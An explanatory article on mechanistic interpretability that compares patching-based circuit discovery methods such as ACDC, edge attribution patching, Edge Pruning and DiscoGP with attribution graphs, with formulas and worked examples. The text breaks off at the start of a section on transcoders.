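# Attribution graphs and patching-based circuit discovery compared

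## What is a circuit, and how is one tested?

Circuit discovery is a branch of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of the computations inside it. Researchers pick one behaviour of a language model, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject, and look for the small part of the network that produces it, called a circuit. To test a proposed circuit, they switch parts of the network off or overwrite their values and check whether the behaviour persists. Most searches now use one of two families of methods, one based on activation patching and the other on attribution graphs. Both rely on the same basic picture of how a language model works.

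### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described what happens next in a way that most circuit work still follows. Each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. The stream does no processing of its own; it is the channel through which the layers communicate. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer i is

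r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where a(i) is the output of the layer's attention heads and m(i) the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron). At the end the model converts the stream into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the likelier the model is to produce that token next.

Attention heads move information between positions. After "The secretaries near the cars", the model must predict "has" or "have" at the position of "cars", so the information that "secretaries" is plural has to reach that position. Only attention can carry it there, because an MLP layer works on one position at a time. The residual stream is a sum, so whatever a head writes in layer 2 is still available to layer 20, and any component can directly affect any later one.

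The hidden units of an MLP layer are its neurons, and each one outputs a single number per token. Some neurons match recognisable concepts, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. The usual explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept across many of them. If so, single neurons are the wrong units to study. Researchers therefore trained a second, wider network to re-express the model's activations as a sum of a few active units, called features. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report in *Circuit Tracing* that features often correspond to concepts people can name.

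Researchers disagree about whether neurons are really so hard to read. Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" in one open model have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. But even if neurons are readable, a model may need many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) found that to hold loss within 2.9% of normal, the smallest Gemma 3 model must keep about 14,000 neurons on each token and the largest about 286,000. Linsefors takes a middle position in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026) and expects superposition only in the residual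 stream.

### Circuits, nodes and edges

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) gave the definition of a circuit that most patching work uses. The paper treats a model as a computational graph, whose nodes are units of computation and whose edges are the connections along which one unit affects another. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. The paper's example is indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The proposed circuit for this task has 26 attention heads.

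Overwriting a node changes the value that every later unit receives, while overwriting an edge changes it for only one chosen receiver. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that most studies test circuits by keeping all the outgoing connections of each selected component, including those the search did not select. Keeping these extra connections can make a circuit look better than it is.

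The number of nodes depends on what counts as a node. The models studied in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 components if a component is an attention head or a whole MLP block, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if it is a single neuron.

The word "circuit" also has an older sense, in which the nodes are features, and Wang and colleagues noted that their own usage was coarser. Both senses are still in use. A circuit may be a couple of dozen attention heads that handle a family of sentences (the IOI circuit covers 15 sentence templates), or a graph of features that were active on a single prompt. These are different kinds of object, even when both descriptions are correct.

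### Prompt pairs and ablation

Most tests begin with two prompts. Take the simplest item in a standard set of subject-verb agreement tasks:

- clean prompt: "The parents", which calls for "are"
- corrupted prompt: "The parent", which calls for "is"

The pair is useful because the prompts are so similar. Both are in English, open with an article and a noun from the same family, and need a verb next. The parts of the model that handle these shared features should behave similarly on both prompts, so a difference between the two runs is likely to concern grammatical number.

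Researchers usually measure the behaviour with the logit difference, here logit(are) − logit(is), which is positive when the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". A change that shifts the logits of all verbs equally doesn't affect this difference. The scale is logarithmic. GPT-2 small averages a logit difference of 3.56 on the IOI task, and on a single prompt a difference of that size means the right name is about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

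Ablation means replacing an activation to remove the information it carries. For example, ablating an attention head's output might remove information about whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Three kinds of replacement are common.

Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. It is easy to do, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may rely on the head's average output as a kind of constant. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

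Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a set of prompts. If the set has as many singular subjects as plural ones, the signal for number averages out, while information common to all the prompts, such as that a verb comes next, remains. The choice of prompts therefore affects which information is removed. For the IOI task, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because an average over ordinary IOI sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which is a clue to the answer.

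The third option copies in the head's value from the corrupted prompt, so the head signals "singular" in a sentence about parents. Researchers call this resample ablation, or activation patching when they think of it as moving a value from one run into another.

These choices affect what counts as the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed this on a tiny transformer whose exact algorithm they knew because its weights were compiled from a program. At each position, the program computes the fraction of characters so far that are the letter x. It uses one of the model's edges only for the token positions that the edge carries. Zero ablation erases those positions, so the circuit must include the edge. But resample ablation replaces the edge's value with one from another input, which carries the same positions, so the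 circuit can leave the edge out. Three search algorithms that used or approximated resample ablation had seemed to fall short when earlier researchers compared their results with the zero-ablation circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges and compared all three with the resample-ablation circuit, which all three recovered perfectly.

### Faithfulness and completeness

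Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, put the two main scores in the form that many later studies adopted. Let m be the average of the chosen measure, say the logit difference, over a set of prompts. Write M for the whole model, C for the circuit, M∖C for everything outside the circuit, and ∅ for the model with every node ablated. Then m(C) is the score when only the circuit runs normally, and

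faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Completeness can be confusing because a lower score is better. A low score means that little of the behaviour remains when the circuit is removed. The following example uses invented figures to show the arithmetic.

| What runs normally | Logit difference |
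|---|---|
| The whole model, M | 4.4 |
| Nothing, ∅ | 0.4 |
| Only the circuit, C | 3.6 |
| Everything except the circuit, M∖C | 0.8 |

The range to explain is 4.4 − 0.4 = 4.0. Faithfulness is (3.6 − 0.4) / 4.0 = 0.8, and completeness is (0.8 − 0.4) / 4.0 = 0.1. The circuit accounts for most of the behaviour, and the rest of the model produces little of it without the circuit.

Both scores can fall below 0 or above 1. If the circuit alone had reached 4.8, its faithfulness would have been 1.1. A score above 1 can occur when a circuit leaves out parts of the model that work against the right answer. For example, the IOI study found heads that make the correct name less likely. A score of 1.1 means the circuit deviates from the model, as does a score of 0.9.

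Wang and colleagues had defined both terms a little differently. They measured faithfulness as the plain gap between the model's performance and the circuit's. The gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's performance. Their completeness criterion is much stricter than the ratio above. It requires the circuit and the full model to perform alike after any subset of the circuit is removed from both. The ratio checks only one of those subsets, the entire circuit. Wang and colleagues found small gaps when they sampled subsets at random and by type of head, but a greedy search for bad cases found gaps as large as 3.09, most of the original logit difference. Checking every subset is infeasible for all but very small circuits. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) points out that 13 edges already give 8,192 subsets, and 400 edges give 2 to the power of 400.

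### Sufficient, necessary, understandable

Faithfulness tests whether a circuit is sufficient, meaning that it can produce the behaviour with everything else ablated. Completeness is closer to a test of whether the circuit is necessary, meaning that the behaviour collapses without it. A circuit can be sufficient without being necessary. If a model has two identical parallel mechanisms, either of which is enough to give the right answer, a circuit that contains just one of them has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, the worst possible result, because the other mechanism still gives the right answer when the circuit is ablated.

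Something like this happens in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the heads that copy the correct name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads that had not been copying the name took over the job. An experimenter who looked only at this result would have concluded that the original copying heads hardly matter.

Tests of necessity need a baseline, because removing almost anything damages a network somewhat. Li and Subramani therefore compared each circuit with a random set of the same size and mix of component types, and counted only the extra damage. Most of their circuits made of heads and MLP blocks passed. But they also compared ablating a task's own circuit with ablating the circuits for other tasks, using the same model and the same test. For circuits found with a gradient-based estimate of patching, ablating the task's own circuit lowered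 accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more on average. A circuit can therefore be necessary for one task because it is necessary for nearly everything the model does. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but the neurons changed from one example to the next.

Studies also differ in how large an effect they require. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), on subject-verb agreement, calls a component necessary only if ablating it reduces the model's preference for the right verb to nearly zero. Li and Subramani count any damage beyond that of the random set as evidence. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

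Ablation doesn't measure whether people can understand a circuit. A list of 26 heads may reproduce a behaviour well and still leave open what each head is doing. Marks and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate how interpretable different units were, and the raters scored learned features well above neurons. Making a circuit easier to read also reduces how much of the behaviour it covers. When the same researchers wanted a circuit small enough to label by hand, they raised the threshold until 86 nodes were left. That circuit gave a sensible account of how a small model handles agreement across a relative clause, but its faithfulness was 0.21.

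The two families of methods give different weight to these demands. Activation patching, its faster approximations and learned masks mostly work with the model's own heads, layers and neurons, so what they find is part of the model, though it may be hard to interpret. Circuit tracing trains a substitute for the MLP layers that is built from more readable features, then draws an attribution graph of how those features affected one another on a given prompt. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the substitute may reach the same output as the original model by a different mechanism, so they check their graphs with interventions on the original model.

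Some methods combine elements of both families. Marks and colleagues apply a patching-style score to learned features, and Arora and colleagues trace attributions through ordinary neurons. Researchers disagree about whether to study the model's own parts or a learned stand-in for them. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, want to drop the stand-in, while Ameisen and colleagues judge that the gain in readability is worth the effort of training one.

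## How do patching and learned masks find a circuit?

All the methods in this family build on one experiment, in which researchers replace the value of part of the model with its value from a different prompt and see whether the answer changes. A language model has too many parts to test them all by hand, so researchers moved from single experiments to automated searches, then to gradient estimates, and finally to masks trained on all the parts at once. They compared these methods with one another on the same models and tasks, but the original comparisons did not include attribution graphs.

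### Patching one part at a time

Activation patching takes three runs of the model. A researcher runs the clean prompt and stores the activations, runs the corrupted prompt and records the output, and then runs the corrupted prompt again while replacing one activation with its stored clean value. If the output shifts towards the clean answer, that activation carries some of the information that differs between the two prompts.

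Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives an example from GPT-2 small. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the corrupted prompt has "Mary" in place of the second "John". Nanda patched the residual stream at one layer and one position at a time. In the early layers, patching has an effect only at the position of the changed name. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect moves to the last position, where the model predicts the next word. The experiment shows where the information travels, but not what the model does with it on the way.

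The direction of copying affects which parts of the model are identified. Suppose a model gets the answer right as long as either head A or head B works. Copying either head's clean values into the corrupted run restores the right answer, so this direction identifies both heads. The reverse, copying corrupted values into the clean run, identifies neither, because the other head still produces the right answer. If the model needs both heads, the results are reversed. Most of the automated methods below copy corrupted values into a clean run, so they can miss parts that have a backup.

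Patching a head also changes the input of every later component, so the result doesn't reveal which connection mattered. Path patching isolates a connection. Wang and colleagues introduced it to work out how the heads in the IOI circuit affect one another. They chose a sending head and a receiver, and proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on an altered one, and store both sets of activations.
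2. Run the original prompt again with the sender at its altered value and all other attention heads held at their original values. Store the value that the receiver computes.
3. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver that stored value, and measure the change in the logit difference.

Step 2 holds the other heads fixed, which blocks every route from the sender to the receiver through a third head. The sender can then affect the receiver only directly and through MLP layers.

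Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. Take a network with two layers, f0 and f1, each of which adds its output to the stream. Written out in full, it computes

f1(f0(x) + x) + f0(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. To test the claim that only certain paths matter, the researcher feeds the real prompt to the copies of x on those paths and a different prompt to the other copies. If the claim is right, the output stays the same.

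Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied path patching to induction, the ability to continue a repeated sequence. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model should predict "athan". The standard explanation involves two attention heads. An early head records at each position which token came before it, and a later head finds the token that followed the previous "N" and copies it. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the paths in this explanation accounted for only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss. The researchers raised this to 48.6% by revising the set of paths, mainly by adding ones through first-layer heads that attend to their own position. Path patching can therefore show that an explanation is incomplete, but someone has to propose the explanation first.

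### ACDC

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, noticed that circuit researchers kept following the same routine. They chose a behaviour and a metric, decided how finely to divide the model, and then patched repeatedly until only the necessary connections were left. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching stage with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts from the whole graph and works backwards from the output:

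1. Take the next node, starting with the output node.
2. For each edge into that node, replace the edge's value with its value on the corrupted prompt.
3. If the model's output changes by less than a threshold, τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Move on to the next node, and stop when none are left.

ACDC normally measures the change with KL divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. Removed edges keep their corrupted values for the rest of the search, so ACDC tests each edge in a shrinking circuit rather than in the intact model. A higher τ gives a smaller circuit.

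One test case was the Greater-Than task. After "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small should prefer two-digit endings above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. These edges covered all five component types in the manual circuit.

ACDC's search tended to miss heads that work against the right answer, such as those in the IOI circuit. In one case the result depended on the order in which the algorithm tried the edges, and performance varied considerably with the choice of metric and corrupted prompts. Its ranking against older methods is also open to argument. Conmy and colleagues scored each method by how well it separated the edges of known circuits from all other edges, using the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They judged ACDC the best overall because it came first on three of their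 five tasks. But Atkinson and Prakash (2024), in a set of course notes titled *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, put ACDC's score across all tasks at 0.596, against 0.692 for an older method based on learned masks. In their view, ACDC mattered mostly because it framed circuit discovery as something that researchers could automate and score.

ACDC's slowness motivated the next step. ACDC needs a new forward pass for every edge it tries, and larger models have more edges and need more compute per pass.

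### Scoring every edge with one gradient

Nanda's attribution patching estimates the effect of each patch instead of running it. The gradient measures how fast the output changes as an activation changes. If a patch changes an activation only slightly, multiplying that change by the gradient should roughly predict the patch's effect on the output. Nanda estimated a speed-up of about 30,000 times for patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL.

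Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). Let L be the measured quantity, such as the logit difference. For an edge from a sender u to a receiver v,

score(u→v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · g(v)

where z(u) is the sender's output on the clean prompt, z′(u) is its output on the corrupted prompt, and g(v) is the gradient of L with respect to the receiver's input on the clean prompt. The dot means that the two vectors are multiplied entry by entry and the results added up.

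For example, suppose z(u) is (2, 1), z′(u) is (0, 1) and g(v) is (0.5, 3). The activation difference is (−2, 0), so the score is −2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = −1, and patching this edge should lower the logit difference by about 1. The second entry contributes nothing despite its steep gradient, because the sender's output there is the same on both prompts.

Three passes supply everything in the formula:

- a forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives z′(u) for every sender;
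- a forward pass on the clean prompt gives z(u) for every sender;
- a backward pass on the clean prompt gives g(v) for every receiver.

The gradient is the same for every edge that ends at v, because v's input is the sum of what all the earlier components have written to the residual stream, and adding a small amount to any one term changes the sum by that amount. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, but they end at only 445 inputs. Each of its 144 attention heads has three (the query and key inputs determine where the head attends, and the value input determines what it copies), each of the 12 MLPs has one, and the output has one. A single backward pass computes all 445 gradients, and scoring the edges then takes only multiplication and addition.

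Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC on IOI, Greater-Than and Python docstring completion, three tasks for which earlier researchers had found circuits by hand. EAP recovered the known edges better than ACDC on two tasks and worse on the third, even though it only approximates the patching that ACDC carries out. On the docstring task, EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects and overstated them by a factor of about two. Some of the worst errors came from edges that start at the token embeddings, where the true effect levelled off as the patch grew while the linear estimate kept rising. Running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges worked better than EAP alone.

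Nanda had seen a similar pattern, with estimates that were good for the outputs of single attention heads but poor for whole residual streams and the first MLP layer. Patching a whole stream is a big change, and a linear estimate is reliable only for small ones. The first MLP layer in GPT-2 small seems to act as an extension of the token embeddings, and tokens are discrete, so there is little reason to expect the model to respond linearly as one token's representation turns into another's. Nanda recommended using attribution patching to find candidates and then checking them with real patching.

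### Zero gradients and EAP-IG

A linear estimate fails completely when the gradient at the clean prompt is zero, as it always is with KL divergence. Before any patching, the two output distributions being compared are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Every edge would then get a score of zero. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using task metrics such as the logit difference.

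Under any metric, EAP can also give a single edge a score of 0 even though patching it would change the metric. Suppose the logit difference L rises with an edge's value x until x reaches 1 and then stays flat, so L = min(x, 1). If the clean value is 3 and the corrupted value is 0, patching the edge would lower L from 1 to 0. But the curve is flat at x = 3, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, repaired this by borrowing integrated gradients, a technique for measuring how much each part of an input contributes to a model's output. Their method, EAP-IG, measures the gradient at several points between the corrupted and the clean input and averages the results:

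score(u→v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · (1/K) Σ g(v, k), summed over k = 1 to K

Here g(v, k) is the gradient at the receiver when the model runs on the blended input e′ + (k/K)(e − e′), where e and e′ are the token embeddings of the clean and the corrupted prompt. The model can process this blend like any other set of vectors, even though it doesn't correspond to any text. With K = 1, the only input is the clean prompt, and the formula reduces to EAP.

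In the invented example, assume x moves in proportion to the blend. With K = 5, it takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The gradient is 1 at the first value and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the score is (0 − 3) × 0.2 = −0.6. The true effect is −1, so the estimate is still rough, but the edge no longer looks irrelevant. Hanna and colleagues chose five steps, which makes EAP-IG about five times slower than EAP. Blended inputs also make KL divergence usable, because its gradient is zero only at the clean prompt.

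They then compared EAP, EAP-IG and real activation patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small, judging each circuit by its faithfulness. EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on every task. The gap was widest on hypernymy (completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems") and on subject-verb agreement with prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet". On agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful at every size below 1,000 edges. EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, which any faithful circuit for that task needs. But on IOI, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits from real patching quickly passed 0.8.

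EAP-IG's ranking was closer than EAP's to that of real patching among the 50 or so most important edges, but EAP's was closer over all edges. The difference between the two methods' total errors was tiny compared with the errors themselves, so consistently smaller errors don't explain EAP-IG's advantage. The exact number of steps matters little. A simpler version that averages the gradients at only the clean and corrupted prompts did about as well on every task except agreement. An earlier variant by Marks and colleagues, which blends activations instead of input embeddings, also performed about as well, but it needs more computation as the model gets deeper.

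### Turning scores into a circuit

EAP and EAP-IG rank edges, so a circuit still has to be selected from the ranking. Syed and colleagues kept the top k edges. This can leave fragments, such as a head that sends information on but receives nothing from the clean prompt. All of that head's inputs have corrupted values, so it contributes no more than a head outside the circuit. When Hanna and colleagues removed such fragments from EAP's agreement circuits, the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits had no edges left.

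They therefore built their circuits backwards from the output. At each step, their algorithm adds the unused edge with the largest score among those leading into the circuit so far, along with its sender if the sender is new, so every node has a route to the output. The algorithm can still pick up nodes with no inputs, which a final clean-up removes. They aimed for a circuit with 1–2% of the model's edges and at least 85% of its performance.

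Both teams ranked edges by the absolute value of their scores, so the circuit can also include parts that work against the right answer.

Hanna and colleagues also found that the smallest EAP circuit for IOI containing at least 90% of the nodes in the manually found circuit had 0% faithfulness. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached 51%. So a few missing edges can disable a circuit that has nearly all the right heads. This weakens the original case for EAP, because Syed and colleagues had measured how well it recovered known edges, not whether its circuits could do the task.

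### Separating token positions

ACDC and EAP normally either include an edge at every token position or leave it out entirely. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) identified two errors caused by adding up an edge's scores across positions. The table uses their illustrative numbers.

| Case | Edge | Score at position 1 | Score at position 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
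| Cancellation | A | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| Cancellation | B | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Overestimation | C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Overestimation | D | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

Edge A has by far the largest effects, but they cancel out, so it ranks below edge B. Edge C has the largest single effect in its pair, but it ranks below edge D, which has a moderate effect twice. Both errors occur in practice. On IOI in GPT-2 small, preventing cancellation changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, whereas drawing a different sample of prompts changed only 3.9%. Preventing overestimation changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for a different sample.

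Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) scores each edge separately at each position. It also adds a type of edge that ordinary EAP lacks, for information that an attention head carries from one position to another. To score one of these edges, PEAP replaces the head's query, key or value at a single position with its corrupted version and recalculates the head's output. It then multiplies the change in that output by the gradient there, much as EAP does.

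Prompts vary in length, and the fifth token of one may have nothing to do with the fifth token of another. Haklay and colleagues dealt with this by dividing prompts into labelled spans, which they call a schema. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", for example, "war" could be labelled the subject, as could the two words "Black Plague" in another prompt. People wrote some of the schemas, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote others. Claude did better when told which tokens most affected the studied model's output. With that information, it put the century and the last two digits of the starting year in separate spans, as the human version did, instead of putting all four digits in one.

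The resulting circuits reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than ordinary EAP circuits on both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. On Greater-Than, they were smaller by several orders of magnitude. Part of this difference comes from how size is counted, because an ordinary circuit has to include each of its edges at every position.

### Making an on/off choice trainable

EAP, EAP-IG and PEAP all score each edge by the effect of changing that edge alone, but a circuit test changes thousands of edges together. If two edges can each compensate for the loss of the other, both may score low, and a ranking would then drop both. Learned masks avoid this by choosing all the parts of the circuit jointly.

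The idea is older than ACDC. In *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) wanted to know whether a trained model already contains a smaller network that can do a given linguistic task. Their method, subnetwork probing, multiplies each weight, neuron or layer by a mask and trains the masks while keeping the model's weights fixed. A mask of 1 keeps the part and a mask of 0 removes it.

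Gradient descent works by making small adjustments, and there is no small adjustment between 0 and 1 if those are the only options. Subnetwork probing therefore trains a softer version of the choice, known as the hard concrete distribution. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) sets out the steps. Each mask has one trainable number, θ. At every training step the method draws a random number U between 0 and 1 and computes

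S = σ((log(U / (1 − U)) + θ) / β)

Z = min(1, max(0, 1.2 × S − 0.1))

The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly S tends towards either end of that range. The second line stretches S to the range from −0.1 to 1.1, then clips the result to between 0 and 1. The mask Z is therefore exactly 0 when S is below 1/12 and exactly 1 when S is above 11/12. In between, Z changes smoothly with θ, so a gradient exists. The higher θ is, the more likely the mask is to be on.

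Training then minimises

(error of the masked model) + λ × (expected number of non-zero masks)

The first term keeps parts that the task needs, and the second removes everything else. A larger λ gives a smaller circuit. After training, the method rounds every mask to 0 or 1. Rounding changes any mask that ended training between those values, so the circuit researchers test may behave slightly differently from the one they trained.

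Conmy and colleagues made three changes to subnetwork probing to adapt it to circuit discovery as an alternative to ACDC. They dropped the small classifier that Cao and colleagues had trained on top of the model. They defined the error as the KL divergence between the masked model's output and the full model's, so the goal was to match the full model rather than to get the right answer. Finally, where the mask was 0, they inserted the corrupted value instead of zero.

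They also found that training masks is risky, because an optimiser with thousands of them to adjust can put together a circuit that the original model never used. As a control, they scrambled a model's attention weights so that it should no longer be capable of induction, and ran the search again. Subnetwork probing still found masks that improved the scrambled model's score, most clearly when masked parts were set to zero, but ACDC did not.

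### Edge Pruning

Masks on nodes are coarse. A head may send useful information to one later component and irrelevant information to twenty others, and a node mask must keep all of those connections or none. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put the masks on edges. If μ(u→v) is the mask on the edge from u to v, the input to v becomes

Σ [μ(u→v) × z(u) + (1 − μ(u→v)) × z′(u)], summed over all earlier components u

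An edge with a mask of 1 carries the value from the current run, and an edge with a mask of 0 carries the value from the corrupted prompt. During training, a mask can also fall between 0 and 1, and the edge then carries a mixture of the two values. In an ordinary transformer, the residual stream holds only the running total of the components' outputs, so one sender cannot be masked for just one receiver. Edge Pruning therefore stores every component's output separately, which takes extra memory.

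The objective again has two parts. One is the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's. The other penalises the gap between the share of edges removed so far, s, and a target share, t:

λ1 × (t − s) + λ2 × (t − s)²

The target rises during training, and the method adjusts λ1 and λ2 to keep pushing the masks toward it. With edge masks alone, training had trouble reaching very small circuits, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a second set of masks on the nodes, which can switch off all of a component's outgoing edges at once. After training, the method sets masks above a threshold such as 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0.

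They compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on four tasks in GPT-2 small, using separate prompts for finding the circuits and for testing them. On a single-template version of IOI and on predicting gendered pronouns, the three methods were close unless the circuits were very small. On Greater-Than and on IOI with 30 templates, Edge Pruning was clearly ahead. Its IOI circuit with 1.2% of the edges was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 3.2%. When all three methods removed 96.6% of the edges, the KL divergence on IOI, where lower is better, came out as follows:

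| Method | 200 training examples | 400 training examples | 100,000 training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 0.88 | too slow to run |
| EAP | 3.47 | 3.66 | 3.78 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Guessing at random between the two names would give a divergence of about 0.69, so the ACDC and EAP circuits did worse than chance. Edge Pruning had two advantages in this comparison. It trains directly on the KL divergence that the test measures, which EAP can't use at all, and it was not compared with EAP-IG, which appeared at around the same time.

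Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two tiny transformers compiled from known programs. Bhaskar and colleagues then applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges and is over 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". With written instructions in the prompt, a circuit of 1,041 edges scored 79.25%, against 82% for the full model. With worked examples instead, a circuit of 1,464 edges scored 87.25%, against 89.25%. The two circuits shared 653 edges, and each worked fairly well with the other's prompts, which suggests that the model solves the task in much the same way in both settings. Even a thousand edges are a lot for people to read, and the researchers examined only a small region by hand, leaving a full explanation to future work.

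### DiscoGP and masks that must work alone

ACDC and Edge Pruning both fill removed edges with values from a corrupted prompt. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) argued in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* that this makes the test too easy. On IOI, the values that edges carried on the clean and corrupted prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. They reasoned that a removed edge therefore still carries most of the information it carried before. Their method, DiscoGP, sets removed edges to zero, so the circuit has to do the task without that information.

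DiscoGP learns masks for individual weights and for edges at the same time. It also deals with the rounding problem differently. During training, the forward pass already uses masks rounded to 0 or 1, and the backward pass uses the gradient of the smooth score behind them. The circuit therefore doesn't change when training ends. Its objective has three terms:

(faithfulness loss) + λc × (completeness loss) + λs × (share of weights and edges kept)

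The faithfulness loss is low when the circuit gives a high probability to the full model's answer. The completeness loss is low when the rest of the model, with the circuit removed, spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. Subnetwork probing and Edge Pruning have no completeness loss, so their training does not penalize leaving a second working mechanism outside the circuit.

Yu and colleagues tested circuits that ACDC and DiscoGP found in GPT-2 small, setting all removed edges to zero. The figures below are for a version of DiscoGP that masks only edges, which is the closest comparison to ACDC.

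| Task | Edges kept, ACDC | Accuracy, ACDC | Edges kept, DiscoGP | Accuracy, DiscoGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical agreement | 3.02% | 85.2% | 2.87% | 95.5% |
| IOI | 2.45% | 51.6% | 2.97% | 100% |
| Factual recall | 2.55% | 0.1% | 3.15% | 96.6% |

With two names to choose from, 51.6% is no better than chance. Whether this counts against ACDC depends on which test is right. ACDC is designed to find the edges that distinguish two similar prompts, assuming that everything the prompts share stays in place. Setting the other edges to zero removes the shared part too. A cosine similarity of 0.996 is expected for prompts that differ in a single name, and the small remaining difference may be exactly what the researcher wants to trace. DiscoGP is instead designed to find the parts of the model that can do the whole task by themselves.

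*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies DiscoGP to speech models. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) used it to test whether training finds the same circuit each time. They added a fourth term to the objective that penalises edges selected in earlier runs. On IOI in GPT-2 small, this produced two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both with 100% accuracy. The circuits shared 96 edges, about twice as many as two random sets of those sizes would share.

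Both circuits also passed the usual check for completeness, because the rest of the model scored about 46%, close to chance, when either one was removed. Yet the rest of the model still contained more than 90% of the edges of the other circuit, which gets every answer right when it runs alone. Poor performance after removing a circuit is therefore weak evidence that a search has found the only mechanism for a task.

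## How does circuit tracing build an attribution graph?

In circuit tracing, researchers start with features that are easier to label, then calculate how much each one contributed to the others on a single prompt. Patching and learned masks instead find the important parts of a model first and leave their interpretation for later. Ameisen and colleagues developed the version of circuit tracing described here by extending a method from Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda's *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*.

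### Training a transcoder

MLP layers are the main obstacle to tracing. A feature before an MLP layer can affect a feature after it through a very large number of neurons. Each neuron responds nonlinearly, so an effect measured on one prompt may not hold on another. Dunefsky and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the layer with a transcoder, a wider network that learns to produce the same output from the same input with only a few units active at a time. For an MLP input x, it computes

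z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

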